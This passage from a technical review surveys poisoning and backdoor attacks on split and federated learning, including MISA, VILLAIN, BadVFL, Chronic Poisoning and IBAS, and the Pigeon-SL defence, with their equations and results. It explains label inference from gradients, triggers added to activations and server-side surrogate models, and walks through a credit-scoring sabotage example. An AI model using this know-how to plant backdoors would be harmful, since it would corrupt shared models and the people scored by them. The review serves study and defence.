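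The second is the client-side weights that go to the fed server for averaging. The attacker starts from the honest average and moves away from it as far as it can, subject to a limit:

Σᵢ ‖w_m − wᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

Here w_m denotes the malicious client's weights, and wᵢ and wⱼ denote those of honest clients. The limit keeps the malicious upload's total squared distance from the honest uploads no greater than that of the most unusual honest upload. A filter that removes outliers would therefore have to remove some honest clients first. A real attacker cannot see the honest clients' weights and would have to estimate them, perhaps from what its own clients would have uploaded if they were honest.

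Wan and colleagues tested MISA on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Both servers replaced ordinary averaging with a robust rule, either the median, a trimmed mean, or Krum, which keeps the one update closest to its neighbours. The table gives the accuracy without an attack and how many percentage points each attack removed.

| | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack (%) | 52.13 | 73.78 | 72.79 |
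| Lost to label flipping | 6.87 | 7.06 | 7.03 |
| Lost to false activations alone | 5.90 | 4.57 | 5.56 |
| Lost to false client-side weights alone | 4.82 | 29.96 | 22.66 |
| Lost to both together (MISA) | 15.19 | 32.97 | 37.86 |

False activations alone did slightly less harm than label flipping, which is a much simpler attack. Under the trimmed mean and the median, most of MISA's effect came from the false weights, which a client in ordinary federated learning can also upload. Much of the vulnerability that the experiment shows in split federated learning therefore comes from its federated component.

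Wan and colleagues attribute the rest of the damage to misalignment: the attack pushes the two parts of the model in incompatible directions. Under the median, the separate attacks lowered performance by a total of 28.22 points, and the joint attack lowered it by 37.86. The pattern is similar under Krum, but under the trimmed mean the joint attack caused a slightly smaller reduction than the two separate attacks combined.

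An older attack, which tailors false weights to the server's averaging rule, did more damage than MISA in one case. It caused losses of 42.13 points under Krum, 27.77 under the trimmed mean and 30.78 under the median. Unlike MISA, it requires the attacker to know which rule the server uses. MISA remained effective when the clients' data were almost identically distributed, although the loss fell to about 20 points.

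### One client after another

Sequential split learning has no averaging to limit a malicious client. Park and colleagues tested it in *Pigeon-SL* with three attacks. In label flipping, the client shifted every label by three places, so a 2 became a 5. In activation tampering, it replaced most of each activation with random noise of the same overall size. In gradient tampering, it reversed the sign of the returned gradient before updating its own layers.

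The effects of the attacks depended on the dataset. On MNIST, with three malicious clients out of 12, label flipping and gradient tampering made test accuracy swing widely from round to round. Activation tampering did less harm, and the undefended model still learned quickly. On CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients out of 20, activation tampering stopped the undefended model from learning anything.

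Wan and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, and false activations alone lowered accuracy by only about five points. Their perturbation was much subtler than Park and colleagues' noise, and their servers used robust averaging, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of training with clients one at a time. The results do suggest that a sequential system has little protection against a crude attack.

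### The pigeonhole defence

One way to defend a sequential system is to look for poisoned data. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Split Learning Using Intraclass-Distance Inflated Loss* (Kohankhaki, Ayad and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing this with a loss function based on distances within a class. Pigeon-SL, the defence by Park and colleagues, instead trains several versions of the model and keeps the best, without trying to identify poisoned data or malicious clients.

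The server first sets N, the largest number of malicious clients to be tolerated, and in each round randomly divides the M clients into N + 1 equal groups. N attackers can be in at most N groups, so at least one group must be entirely honest. This is the pigeonhole principle, which gives the method its name. With 20 clients and N = 4, for example, there are five groups of four.

A round then runs as follows.

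1. Every group starts from the same client-side and server-side weights.
2. The clients in each group train in turn, as in ordinary split learning, with a separate copy of the server's layers for each group.
3. The last client in each group runs a shared set of labelled examples through its layers and sends the activations to the server, which calculates the group's validation loss.
4. The server keeps the weights of the group with the lowest loss and discards the others.
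5. The last client of the winning group passes its client-side weights to the first client of every new group.

A malicious last client could send honest activations in step 3, win the selection and then pass on damaged weights in step 5. To prevent this, the first client in each new group runs the shared examples through the weights it received and sends the resulting activations to the server. There are N + 1 first clients, so at least one is honest. If the weights were damaged, its activations will differ from those the server used for validation, and the server will discard the winning group and choose another.

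Each round discards most of the clients' work. With five groups, the model keeps the updates from only four of the 20 clients. A second version, Pigeon-SL+, compensates by training the winning group another N times, so the model receives as many updates per round as in ordinary split learning.

Park and colleagues give formulas for the clients' computation. M is the number of clients, D the number of training examples per client, V the number of shared examples and R = N + 1 the number of groups. Ordinary split learning processes MD examples per round, Pigeon-SL processes MD + 2RV, and Pigeon-SL+ processes (2M − M/R)D + 2RV. The 2RV term covers the validation and the check on the weights. The table below shows the computation for the CIFAR-10 experiments, where M was 20, D was 2,500 and V was 3,000. The last column is the probability that a randomly picked group contains at least one attacker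 when N clients are malicious.

| Attackers tolerated (N) | Groups | Clients per group | Cost of Pigeon-SL | Cost of Pigeon-SL+ | Random group contains an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary split learning) | 1 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 62% |
| 9 | 10 | 2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 71% |

Both versions learned steadily under all three attacks in the experiments. With four attackers on CIFAR-10, they trained successfully under the activation tampering that had defeated the undefended model. On MNIST under the same attack, ordinary split learning converged quickly, but Pigeon-SL+ ended with better accuracy. Park and colleagues also added their grouping and selection to split federated learning, which trained very slowly on CIFAR-10 under every attack despite a learning rate ten times higher.

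The defence became less effective as the number of attackers grew. Accuracy and speed both fell, as expected when each group contains fewer clients. Park and colleagues prove that training still converges at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, but using more groups can slow it down.

### Does the lowest loss identify an honest group?

The pigeonhole principle guarantees that an honest group exists, but not that the server will choose it. Park and colleagues accept that a mixed group may have the lowest loss. They argue that in that case its honest members must have outweighed the attackers, so the model is still good.

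This argument is strong for simple sabotage, because the winning group's validation loss can never be higher than that of an honest group that started the round from the same weights. If an attacker's group wins, its model is therefore at least as good as the honest group's on the shared examples. Small amounts of damage also cannot build up unnoticed over many rounds if those examples reveal them.

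The argument is weaker for damage that the shared validation examples barely measure. If a rare disease accounts for 1% of 3,000 examples, an attack that raises the average loss on those 30 cases by 2 raises the overall loss by only 0.02. Chance differences between groups could easily be larger.

The server also sends the shared validation examples to every client before training. A malicious client can train on them to lower its group's validation loss without improving the model on anything else, and the lower loss can hide harm it does to the model on other inputs. Keeping the validation set private would prevent this, but the method needs clients to process the examples.

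An honest group may also have a high validation loss. In Park and colleagues' set-up, every client's data come from the same distribution, so honest groups are much alike. If each hospital in a network sees different diseases, a group of two honest hospitals could easily have a higher validation loss than a larger or luckier group that includes an attacker. The server would then repeatedly discard the contributions of hospitals with unusual patients.

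A malicious first client in a group can exploit the check on the weights by sending false activations for the shared examples, even though it received the correct weights. The server detects a mismatch but can't tell whether the previous client passed on bad weights or the new one sent false activations. If the server follows the rule and discards the winning group, the attacker has removed an honest group's work and perhaps promoted its own group's. With four attackers among 20 clients in five randomly ordered groups, at least one attacker could do this in about 72% of rounds.

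In Pigeon-SL+, a malicious client could also behave honestly until its group is selected and then attack during the N extra rounds of training. The method's cost formula includes no further validation after those rounds. The experiments did not test this strategy, since their attackers used the same attack throughout.

A backdoor is even harder to detect because the shared examples contain no triggers, so a group that has learned one can have the same validation loss as an honest group. If the losses are equal, the server in Pigeon-SL in effect chooses at random. With four malicious clients out of 20, it would choose a group with an attacker in 62% of rounds.

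## Can a client without labels plant a backdoor?

In published experiments, clients without labels have planted working backdoors, provided they knew at least one record of the class they wanted the model to predict. But the results vary widely. On the same image dataset, the best-known attack's success rate ranges from 99% in the original paper to chance level in a 2026 re-run.

Planting a backdoor is much easier for a client that has labels. It can put the trigger on some of its own examples, give them the label it wants and train as usual. Shabbir and colleagues describe client-side attacks of this kind, citing *How to backdoor split learning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) among others. The client trains its own layers to respond to the trigger and still work normally on clean data. It may also use an auxiliary model that distinguishes clean examples from triggered ones. If the trigger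 is in the input, the client doesn't need to alter any activations once the model is in use.

In vertical split learning, the client has no labels to change. Suppose a bank and an online shop train a credit-scoring model together, and someone at the shop wants it to rate certain customers as safe borrowers. The bank holds the repayment records, so the shop can't relabel anyone. It has to put the trigger on customers already labeled "safe", because a trigger on the others would teach the server to link the pattern with default. But the shop doesn't know which customers have that label. It also can't see the server's layers, so it can't calculate which pattern would influence them most.

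*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes these two obstacles and presents an attack that several later papers use as a test case. As in most attacks of this kind, the client first infers which records belong to the target class, then alters the activations it sends for those records. The server trains on the altered activations with the correct labels and so learns to associate the alteration with the target class.

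### Inferring labels from gradients

The returned gradient carries information about the label because its size depends on how wrong the server's prediction was. For a model with two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss,

∂L/∂h = (p − t) ∂z/∂h

Here p is the probability the server assigns to the target class, t is 1 if the record belongs to that class and 0 otherwise, and z is the server's score before it becomes a probability.

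A well-trained server predicts both target and non-target records well, so a small gradient alone doesn't reveal a record's class. VILLAIN therefore uses a test called embedding swapping. The client sends a record's real activation and notes the gradient, g. The next time that record comes up, the client sends the activation of a known target-class record instead and notes the new gradient, ĝ. If the record also belongs to the target class, the swap hardly affects the loss. Otherwise, the server confidently predicts the wrong class and the gradient grows.

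Suppose the server assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct class for the real activation, and 0.9 to the target class for the swapped one. The swap then leaves the size of p − t at 0.1 for a target record but raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 for any other record. If ∂z/∂h stays the same, that record's gradient becomes nine times as large.

The client treats a record as a member of the target class if

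‖ĝ‖/‖g‖ ≤ θ and ‖g‖ ≤ μ

where θ and μ are thresholds. The second condition is needed because a large original gradient could make the ratio small whatever the label.

Every swap also gives the server a false activation, so swapping too often would damage the model. To limit the damage, the client trains a small classifier on its own activations and tests only the most likely candidates. On CIFAR-10, the inference step alone lowered accuracy from 79.26% to 78.10%.

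Whether the backdoor works depends largely on how accurately the client infers labels. Bai and colleagues combined their trigger with three other inference methods on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was 17% when only 19% of the records the client picked belonged to the target class, 79% when 68% did, and 85% when 76% did. With VILLAIN's own inference method, 96% of the picked records belonged to the target class, and the success rate was 99%.

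### Adding a trigger to the activations

Once it has found enough target records, the client sends h′ = h + E instead of h. The trigger E contains positive and negative shifts at some positions in the activation and is zero elsewhere. VILLAIN uses the positions that already vary most between records, where a shift is harder to notice.

To see why this works, suppose a simplified server has a separate weight u for the trigger, so that a trigger of size E adds uE to the score z. For a target record, the gradient for u is (p − 1)E. Since p is always below 1, this gradient is negative when E is positive, so each poisoned record raises u. A real server has no separate weight for the trigger, so the link between the trigger and the target label has to form in weights that also process honest activations. In the experiments, a stable backdoor took two to nine passes through the data.

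The client also varies the trigger at random during training so the server learns the general pattern rather than one exact version. Before the attack, the client trains its own layers at a higher learning rate, which increases their influence on the final prediction.

The main tests had two participants, each with half the features, and the attacker altered its activations for 1% of the training examples. On CIFAR-10, that is 500 of 50,000 images, or a tenth of the target class. The datasets included CINIC-10 (a larger set of small photographs), ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), and two sets of financial records. The table compares VILLAIN with a simpler attack that uses the same label inference but overwrites part of the activation with a fixed pattern.

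| Dataset | Picked records that were in the target class (%) | Success with overwriting (%) | Success with VILLAIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.03 | 96.53 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.08 | 23.66 | 98.68 |
| CINIC-10 | 93.19 | 64.56 | 99.55 |
| ImageNette | 90.41 | 32.39 | 92.79 |
| Bank Marketing | 94.05 | 59.43 | 97.84 |
| Give-Me-Some-Credit | 95.18 | 92.27 | 100.00 |

The overwriting attack also lacked the random variation, so adding alone does not explain the gap between the last two columns. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from 78.29% to 76.87%.

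### Trigger vectors and poisoned features

Some attackers skip the inference step because they start with more labels. In *Backdoor attack against split neural network-based vertical federated learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the attacker obtains a small set of labelled target-class records offline. According to *SecureSplit*, the attacker then replaces its activations for those records with a trigger vector during training. The vector's values stay within the largest values found in clean activations.

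*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2024) puts the trigger in the attacker's raw features instead. The attacker first estimates the training labels using an auxiliary dataset. It then places the trigger in records from another class, choosing the position with a saliency map that shows which features matter most to a model's output. The altered features produce activations closer to those of the target class. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also puts the trigger in the input. Its attacker sees only its own data and the gradients the server returns for it, and needs one known target record.

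### Who can set off the backdoor

To use VILLAIN's backdoor or the one from He and colleagues, the attacker has to send the triggered activation when the model makes a prediction. This is usually possible in vertical split learning. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that for each prediction, the label holder sends out a record's ID and every party returns its activation. In the credit-scoring example, the shop would know which customer the bank was asking about and could add the trigger only for customers it favoured. It could no longer do this if someone honest took over its part of the model.

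The triggers in BadVFL and the attack by Xuan and colleagues are in the input features, so the attacker does not need to control the activations at that point. An input trigger is more serious in this respect, because a customer might be able to create it by buying certain things, and the backdoor could keep working after an honest operator took over the trained layers.

Putting the trigger in the input features may also be less reliable than putting it in the activations. Zhao and colleagues found that activation triggers worked better on a set of satellite images, whether the attacker supplied half of the server's input or a sixteenth. They suggest that the client's layers weaken a feature trigger before it reaches the server. Bai and colleagues had more success with a version of VILLAIN that puts the trigger in the features. Small triggers succeeded more than 98% of the time on five of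 the six datasets, but on ImageNette the success rate rose from 42% with the smallest trigger to 99% with the largest.

An attacker that controls its activations at prediction time may not need a trigger. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) describes an attack that replaces the client's activations with malicious ones built to resemble the target class. The attack still depends on label inference, and it works less well if the attacker's features carry little information about the class. It can also amplify the malicious activations, though this could make them easier to detect.

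Part of the success rate of VILLAIN and similar attacks may come from the attacker's control over its share of the input, rather than from anything the server learned during training. A useful baseline would be how often the same client could force the target prediction on an honestly trained model. With two participants holding half the features each, that rate could be high.

### Fewer features and more participants

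The attacker has less influence when it holds a smaller share of the features. Bai and colleagues divided the features equally among up to 16 participants, one of them malicious.

| Participants | Correct picks, CIFAR-10 (%) | Success, CIFAR-10 (%) | Success, ImageNette (%) | Success, MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.08 | 98.68 | 92.79 | 100.00 |
| 4 | 91.17 | 98.57 | 80.64 | 100.00 |
| 8 | 72.31 | 65.59 | 62.19 | 94.86 |
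| 16 | 65.39 | 23.57 | 36.89 | 87.16 |

Label inference gets worse with more participants, partly because a swapped activation changes less of the server's input. But worse inference can't fully explain the drop in backdoor success. With 16 participants, 65% of the picks on CIFAR-10 were correct and the backdoor succeeded 24% of the time. With two participants, one of the weaker inference methods was right for 68% of its picks, but the backdoor succeeded 79% of the time. Most of the difference probably comes from the 15 other sets of activations the server receives, which contradict the trigger.

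Attackers can make up for a small share by working together. In *SecureSplit*'s undefended runs on CIFAR-10, VILLAIN's success rose from 76% with one malicious client out of four to 97% with three out of eight. With the same change, the success of the attack by He and colleagues rose from 72% to 99%, and BadVFL's from 47% to 87%. Zhao and colleagues also found that two attackers with the same target did better than one, but that attackers with different targets interfered with each other.

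### How the attacks fared in later tests

Three papers from 2026 re-ran these attacks without a defence, and their results on CIFAR-10 differ widely. The table shows success rates in per cent. The second row includes a result for the attack *ProtoGuard-SL* calls SplitNN, which appears to be He and colleagues' method.

| Attack | *ProtoGuard-SL* | *SecureSplit* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
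| VILLAIN | 92 | 76 | 9.99 |
| He and colleagues | 95 | 72 | 88.04 |
| BadVFL | 89 | 47 | 15.49 |

*ProtoGuard-SL* and *SecureSplit* share an author, and both used four clients, one of them malicious. Both papers introduce a defence, which was a reason to choose settings where the attacks worked. *ProtoGuard-SL* poisoned 5% of the activations and *SecureSplit* 1%, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

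Zhao and colleagues instead built a benchmark, BVBench, to compare nine attacks under the same conditions. Besides CIFAR-10, they used five datasets whose features divide more naturally between parties. The "no effect" column below shows the approximate score of a model that ignores the trigger, calculated as 100 divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | Parties | No effect (%) | VILLAIN (%) | He and colleagues (%) | BadVFL (%) | Xuan and colleagues (%) |
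|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10.0 | 9.99 | 88.04 | 15.49 | 57.19 |
| Satellite | 16 | 25.0 | 15.10 | 100.00 | 7.92 | 26.23 |
| KUHAR | 2 | 5.6 | 0.04 | 72.11 | 5.31 | 6.76 |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 20.0 | 26.34 | 98.84 | 20.38 | 73.60 |
| Vehicle | 2 | 33.3 | 40.87 | 87.61 | 36.64 | 93.27 |
| NUS-WIDE | 5 | 50.0 | 55.27 | 82.04 | 49.86 | 99.15 |

Against that baseline, VILLAIN and BadVFL barely worked on any dataset. A rate of 55% on NUS-WIDE is low for a task with only two classes. VILLAIN sometimes worked better as sabotage than as a backdoor. On KUHAR, it cut the model's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every class equally, from 62.93 to 12.43.

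It isn't clear why VILLAIN failed so completely. A different network is an unlikely cause, because Bai and colleagues had tried five kinds of client network and servers of three to seven layers on CIFAR-10, and the attack's success rate never fell below 95%. Zhao and colleagues trained every model with Adam, whereas the original experiments used plain gradient descent. This could matter because VILLAIN's label test relies on thresholds for gradient size. The client's activations in Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments also had 512 values instead of 64, so a trigger of the same length would have covered a smaller share of them. Neither paper tests these explanations.

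The attack by He and colleagues is the only one in the table that stayed well above the baseline on all six datasets. It is also the only one there that starts with several correctly labelled target records and doesn't have to infer the rest. But extra labels do not guarantee success. PMP, another attack in the benchmark with the same advantage, reached only 50% on CIFAR-10.

### How much the attacker must know

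Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of label quality with LFBA, a 2025 attack that infers labels from gradients. On the Vehicle data, reducing label quality by 20% could lower the success rate by more than 25%. On the satellite images, the attack failed even with perfect labels. They also found that gradients separate the classes well only early in training, while the client's activations become useful only after its layers have learned something. To avoid instability, VILLAIN waits several passes before it starts swapping, so it could miss the best time to infer labels.

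Their main objection is that the attacker shouldn't know any labels. The label holder doesn't have to tell the other parties what the model predicts, how many classes there are or which records belong to each class. They conclude that none of the existing attacks is feasible under that assumption.

The assumption seems too strict for some collaborations. A shop that supplies data for credit scoring could easily guess the purpose, and if one of its employees had repaid a loan from the bank, the shop would know that employee's record was "safe". VILLAIN needs only one such record. The attack that did best in the benchmark needs several, which would be harder to find.

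Zhao and colleagues also outline how an attacker might plant a backdoor without labels. The attacker would sort its records into clusters, give each cluster its own trigger, and learn what the triggers do by trying them on the finished model. This requires one party to plant several backdoors at once, which existing attacks do poorly. On the satellite images, the attack by He and colleagues succeeded every time for the most common class but failed completely for all the others.

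Nearly all the attacks also worked best against the most common class when they had a single target. This would protect a model if the attacker wanted a rare outcome, such as a diagnosis that few patients receive, but it would do little to protect the bank, because most borrowers repay their loans and "safe" is probably the most common class.

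## Can a server plant a backdoor without seeing the data?

A server can plant a backdoor in a small image classifier without seeing any of the client's images, if it has similar images of its own. The server can't put a trigger on images it never sees or edit the client's layers, so researchers at first had reason to doubt that such an attack would work. An early test in 2023 mostly failed, and the researchers who ran it concluded that split learning resists these attacks. Later attacks usually succeeded more than 75% of the time in their inventors' own tests, probably because the server used a better imitation of the client's layers.

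A backdoor can be useful even to a server that keeps running its layers after training. The server could return any prediction, but it receives only activations, so it needs a way to recognise which inputs to misclassify, and a trigger provides one. A backdoor can also keep working after the server loses control of the model. Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, assume that a trusted third party usually stores both parts of the finished model.

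### Steering the client's layers

The server influences the client mainly through the gradient it returns. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) showed in *Unleashing the Tiger* how much control this gives the server. Their method, feature-space hijacking, is a privacy attack that reconstructs the client's images. The server abandons the client's training task and instead trains three networks on public images of the same kind, such as faces if the client's images are faces.

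- A pilot network turns an image into an activation of the same size as the client's.
- A decoder turns the pilot network's activations back into images.
- A discriminator, D, learns to tell the pilot network's activations from the client's.

The server then sends the client the gradient of a new loss, log(1 − D(h)), where h is the client's activation and D(h) is the probability the discriminator assigns to h having come from the pilot network. When the client updates its layers with this gradient, it unknowingly trains them to produce activations that look like the pilot network's. Once the two sets of activations overlap, the decoder also works on the client's, so the server can recover the private images.

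The server in these experiments did not know the client's architecture or the model's task. It reconstructed handwritten digits after about 1,000 training iterations and faces after about 3,000. Giving the client more layers slowed the attack but made little difference to the final images. The attack also works in a U-shaped split, because the server can send arbitrary values to the client's last layers and ignore the gradient that comes back.

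Pasquini and colleagues argue that a server can push the client's layers towards any function it chooses, which would presumably include one with a backdoor. But the hijacked model no longer learns the client's task. This is a problem for planting a backdoor, because the model has to stay accurate, and it also makes the attack detectable, as Liu and colleagues point out.

The discriminator also compares the overall distributions of activations and doesn't check whether the client and the pilot network produce similar activations for the same image. The client trains only on clean images, so a match between the two distributions is weak evidence of how its layers will respond to a trigger.

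### The surrogate client

Tajalli and colleagues tested server-side backdoors under conditions that favoured the attacker. The server knew the architecture of the client's layers and had as much data as each client, drawn from the same distribution. The trigger was an 8 × 8 square of random pixels, which covers about 8% of an MNIST image.

In their first attack, the server secretly runs a surrogate client, a copy of the client's layers with different starting weights. Half of the surrogate's training images carry the trigger. The server combines the losses of the honest client and the surrogate:

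L = α L_honest + (1 − α) L_surrogate

It then updates its own layers and sends gradients of L to both clients. The researchers tried values of α down to 0.04, which gives the surrogate's loss 96% of the weight.

The poisoned images can affect the honest client's layers only indirectly, through changes to the server's weights. The honest client's activations don't appear in L_surrogate, so the gradient the client receives is just α times the usual one. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels a constant factor like this.

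The attack worked well on MNIST with two of the three networks tested, with a success rate of up to 100%. It mostly failed on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with isolated successes of up to about 79%. These occurred mainly when the client held the fewest layers, and often when only one client took part.

### The autoencoder

The second attack rewrites the activations. The server first trains two complete copies of the split model on its own data, one on clean images and one on images with the trigger. It collects pairs of activations from the two copies and trains an autoencoder to turn the clean version into the triggered one. During the real training run, the server passes half of the client's activations through this autoencoder before using them.

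Clean accuracy stayed close to that of an honestly trained model, but the attack success rate was near zero in most cases, and often below chance. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's output somehow made the model unlearn the trigger. One possible reason is that the server kept the true labels for the rewritten activations, which would have trained its layers to classify triggered images correctly. Their description of the attack doesn't mention changing the labels.

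Another likely problem is that the autoencoder learned from two models the server had trained separately. Two networks with the same architecture can encode an image very differently if they start from different weights, so the autoencoder's activations may have looked nothing like what the real client's layers would output for a triggered image.

### Why the attacks seemed bound to fail

Tajalli and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for doubting that server-side backdoors can work. In a simplified network with one neuron per layer, the gradient for a client's weight is

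∂L/∂w = g · σ′(z) · a

where g is the gradient from the server, σ′(z) is the slope of the activation function and a is the input to that weight. On a poisoned image, the input would be a different number, a′. To give an honest client the same update as a poisoned one, the server would have to multiply g by a′/a. It would need a similar correction for every earlier layer, and it knows none of these values because it can't see the input. In a real layer the ratio also differs from one weight to the next, so no single correction would be right for all of them.

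Suppose one pixel is always black in the client's images, with a value of 0, and the trigger turns it white, with a value of 1. If a weight in the client's first layer connects only to that pixel, its gradient is always 0, because the gradient is proportional to the pixel's value, so nothing the server sends can train that weight to respond to the trigger.

But the weight may not need training. If its random starting value is 0.4, the white pixel already shifts the neuron's input by 0.4. If the server knew what to look for, its layers could learn to recognise how that shift changes the activations. The client's layers would then only have to pass on the trigger's effect.

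Tajalli and colleagues explain their success on MNIST in much the same way. The digits are so simple that a few convolutional layers preserve the trigger, and the server's poisoned layers can respond to it. The attack also worked on handwritten letters, which resemble MNIST, but failed on a version of Fashion-MNIST reduced to five classes. This suggests the kind of image mattered more than the number of classes.

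Even on MNIST, the backdoor was fragile. In early tests with a 4 × 4 trigger, the success rate never exceeded 30%. When the researchers took a model with a 100% success rate and retrained only its final layer on clean digits, the rate fell to 57%.

They concluded that split learning is "highly resistant" to these attacks, but the evidence shows only that two particular methods usually failed. The theoretical argument shows that it is hard to train a backdoor into the client's layers, but it doesn't show that a backdoor has to be in those layers.

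### Steal, fine-tune, implant

Later that year, Yu, Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *How to backdoor split learning*. Their server-side attack steers how the client's layers learn, and they report high success rates with no harm to the main task. Xi, Peng and Tang explain in *IBAS* (2025) that the method borrows from feature-space hijacking and uses a backdoored model on the server as the target for the client's layers. They object that the attack would significantly reduce the model's accuracy if the server had too little public data.

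Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a three-stage attack in *Chronic Poisoning*. The server trains a surrogate of the client's layers, called the shadow model, and then guides the real client towards it.

1. **Steal.** Client and server train normally. After each client's turn, the server freezes its own layers and trains the surrogate on its small dataset, which includes some triggered images labelled with the target class. The surrogate has to produce activations that the server's existing layers can use.
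2. **Fine-tune.** The server trains the surrogate and its own layers together on the same dataset, without the clients. This improves both ordinary accuracy and the backdoor.
3. **Implant.** The server freezes the surrogate and its own main layers. It sends the clients gradients that combine the ordinary loss with a discriminator's loss, which rewards activations that resemble the surrogate's.

This attack differs from feature-space hijacking mainly by keeping the ordinary loss in the third stage. In feature-space hijacking, the client's layers lose what they have learned about the task. During the first two stages, the server also trains an auxiliary classifier to separate clean from triggered activations. This makes the surrogate more sensitive to the trigger, and it raised the attack success rate on MNIST by about eight points.

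The experiments used ten clients and ResNet18, a common image network, with a white square as the trigger. For CIFAR-10, the server had 2,500 images, 100 of them with the trigger, and the clients had 47,500 in total. The table shows the results when the client held the network's first residual block as well as the layers before it. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack (%) | Clean accuracy after attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
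|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 94.3 | 92.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.6 | 87.5 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 91.2 |

The backdoor worked, but it lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on every dataset. On MNIST, the error rate rose from 0.9% to 5.7%, which a client familiar with the task would probably notice, although Yu and colleagues call the effect limited. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 52% to 99%, depending on the pair of original and target classes.

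The attack worked less well on all four datasets when the client held fewer layers, whereas Tajalli and colleagues had generally found the opposite. Yu and colleagues suggest that a larger client-side model has more capacity to encode the trigger.

The results don't show that the clients' layers learned the trigger, though. The server trained its own layers on triggered activations in the second stage, and the clients processed only clean images in the third. The third stage may have worked by making the clients' activations similar enough to the surrogate's for the server's layers to recognise the trigger.

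### Replacing a few activations

The attack in *IBAS* needs no discriminator. The server builds a surrogate of the client's layers, uses it to compute activations for triggered images, and replaces a few of the client's activations with these.

The surrogate, which Xi and colleagues call a parrot model, learns during ordinary training. After each pass through the client's data, the server freezes its own layers, places the surrogate in front of them, and trains it on public images with the same loss function. Because the server's layers have adapted to the real client, the surrogate can do well only by producing activations that those layers can already use.

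This differs from Tajalli and colleagues' surrogate client, which trained at the same time as the server's layers. Those layers could adapt separately to the surrogate and the real client, so they could learn a trigger that appeared only in the surrogate's activations.

If the server doesn't know how many layers the client has, it can find out by training several surrogates of increasing depth and comparing their losses. The loss falls as layers are added and levels off once the surrogate is as deep as the client's part of the model.

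The attack then proceeds batch by batch.

1. The client sends activations h₁, …, h_N with labels y₁, …, y_N.
2. The server runs triggered public images through the surrogate and picks some of the resulting activations.
3. It substitutes these for the client's activations at a randomly chosen set of positions, I, and changes the labels at those positions to the target class, t.
4. It computes the loss on the mixed batch, updates its own layers and returns the gradients to the client.

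The combined loss is

L = −(1/N) [ Σ_{i∈I} log p_i(t) + Σ_{j∉I} log p_j(y_j) ]

where p_i(t) is the probability the server's layers give the target class for a substituted activation, and p_j(y_j) is the probability they give the correct class for a genuine one. The first sum trains the backdoor and the second trains the main task.

In most experiments, the server replaced one activation in each batch of 32. One activation can have a large effect once the model has learned its main task. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for each of the 31 genuine activations, and gives the target class a probability of 0.1 for the substituted one. The genuine activations add 31 × 0.105 = 3.3 to the batch's total loss and the substituted one adds 2.3, so about 3% of the batch accounts for 41% of the loss. The attack still had a high success rate when the server replaced only one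 activation in 128.

Xi and colleagues call the server semi-honest, which usually means that a party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should. A server that swaps activations and labels breaks the protocol, even though the client can't see the swap.

### How close it comes to data poisoning

On CIFAR-10, Xi and colleagues compared their attack with ordinary data poisoning and three earlier server-side attacks, using four triggers. BadNet is a small patch, SIG adds faint stripes to the whole image, Blended mixes in a second pattern, and WaNet warps the image slightly. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in per cent. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 87.20%.

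| Attack | BadNet | SIG | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 86.23 / 99.12 | 85.52 / 98.74 | 84.50 / 98.91 | 84.76 / 99.92 |
| Surrogate client | 80.40 / 11.91 | 81.72 / 17.55 | 80.79 / 14.60 | 65.28 / 2.62 |
| Autoencoder | 10.49 / 92.42 | 11.12 / 56.31 | 12.37 / 44.97 | 12.85 / 80.29 |
| Chronic Poisoning | 38.74 / 83.80 | 39.46 / 86.44 | 56.85 / 89.93 | 10.00 / 100 |
| IBAS | 86.22 / 96.92 | 86.32 / 98.62 | 85.11 / 84.34 | 84.24 / 77.85 |

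IBAS came within about two points of data poisoning with the BadNet patch, at almost identical clean accuracy, and matched data poisoning with the SIG stripes. It fell short by 15 and 22 points with the other two triggers. So a server that has never seen the client's images can do about as well as an attacker who can edit them, but only with some triggers.

The quality of the surrogate probably explains much of this gap. The client held three convolutional layers. The BadNet backdoor succeeded 14% of the time when the surrogate had one layer and 94% when it had two. The WaNet backdoor stayed below 3% with one or two layers and reached 84% with three. WaNet's subtle warp seems to need a more faithful copy of the client's layers than BadNet's patch does.

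The paper's figures are not fully consistent. Its main comparison lists 96.92% for BadNet, but a table comparing split points lists 86.92% for what appears to be the same experiment. The lower figure is probably a typo, since the higher one also appears in the comparison of surrogate depths. The results for Blended also differ (84.34% and 71.75%), and WaNet's differ by about six points. These differences don't change the overall result, but they make the exact gap between IBAS and data poisoning uncertain.

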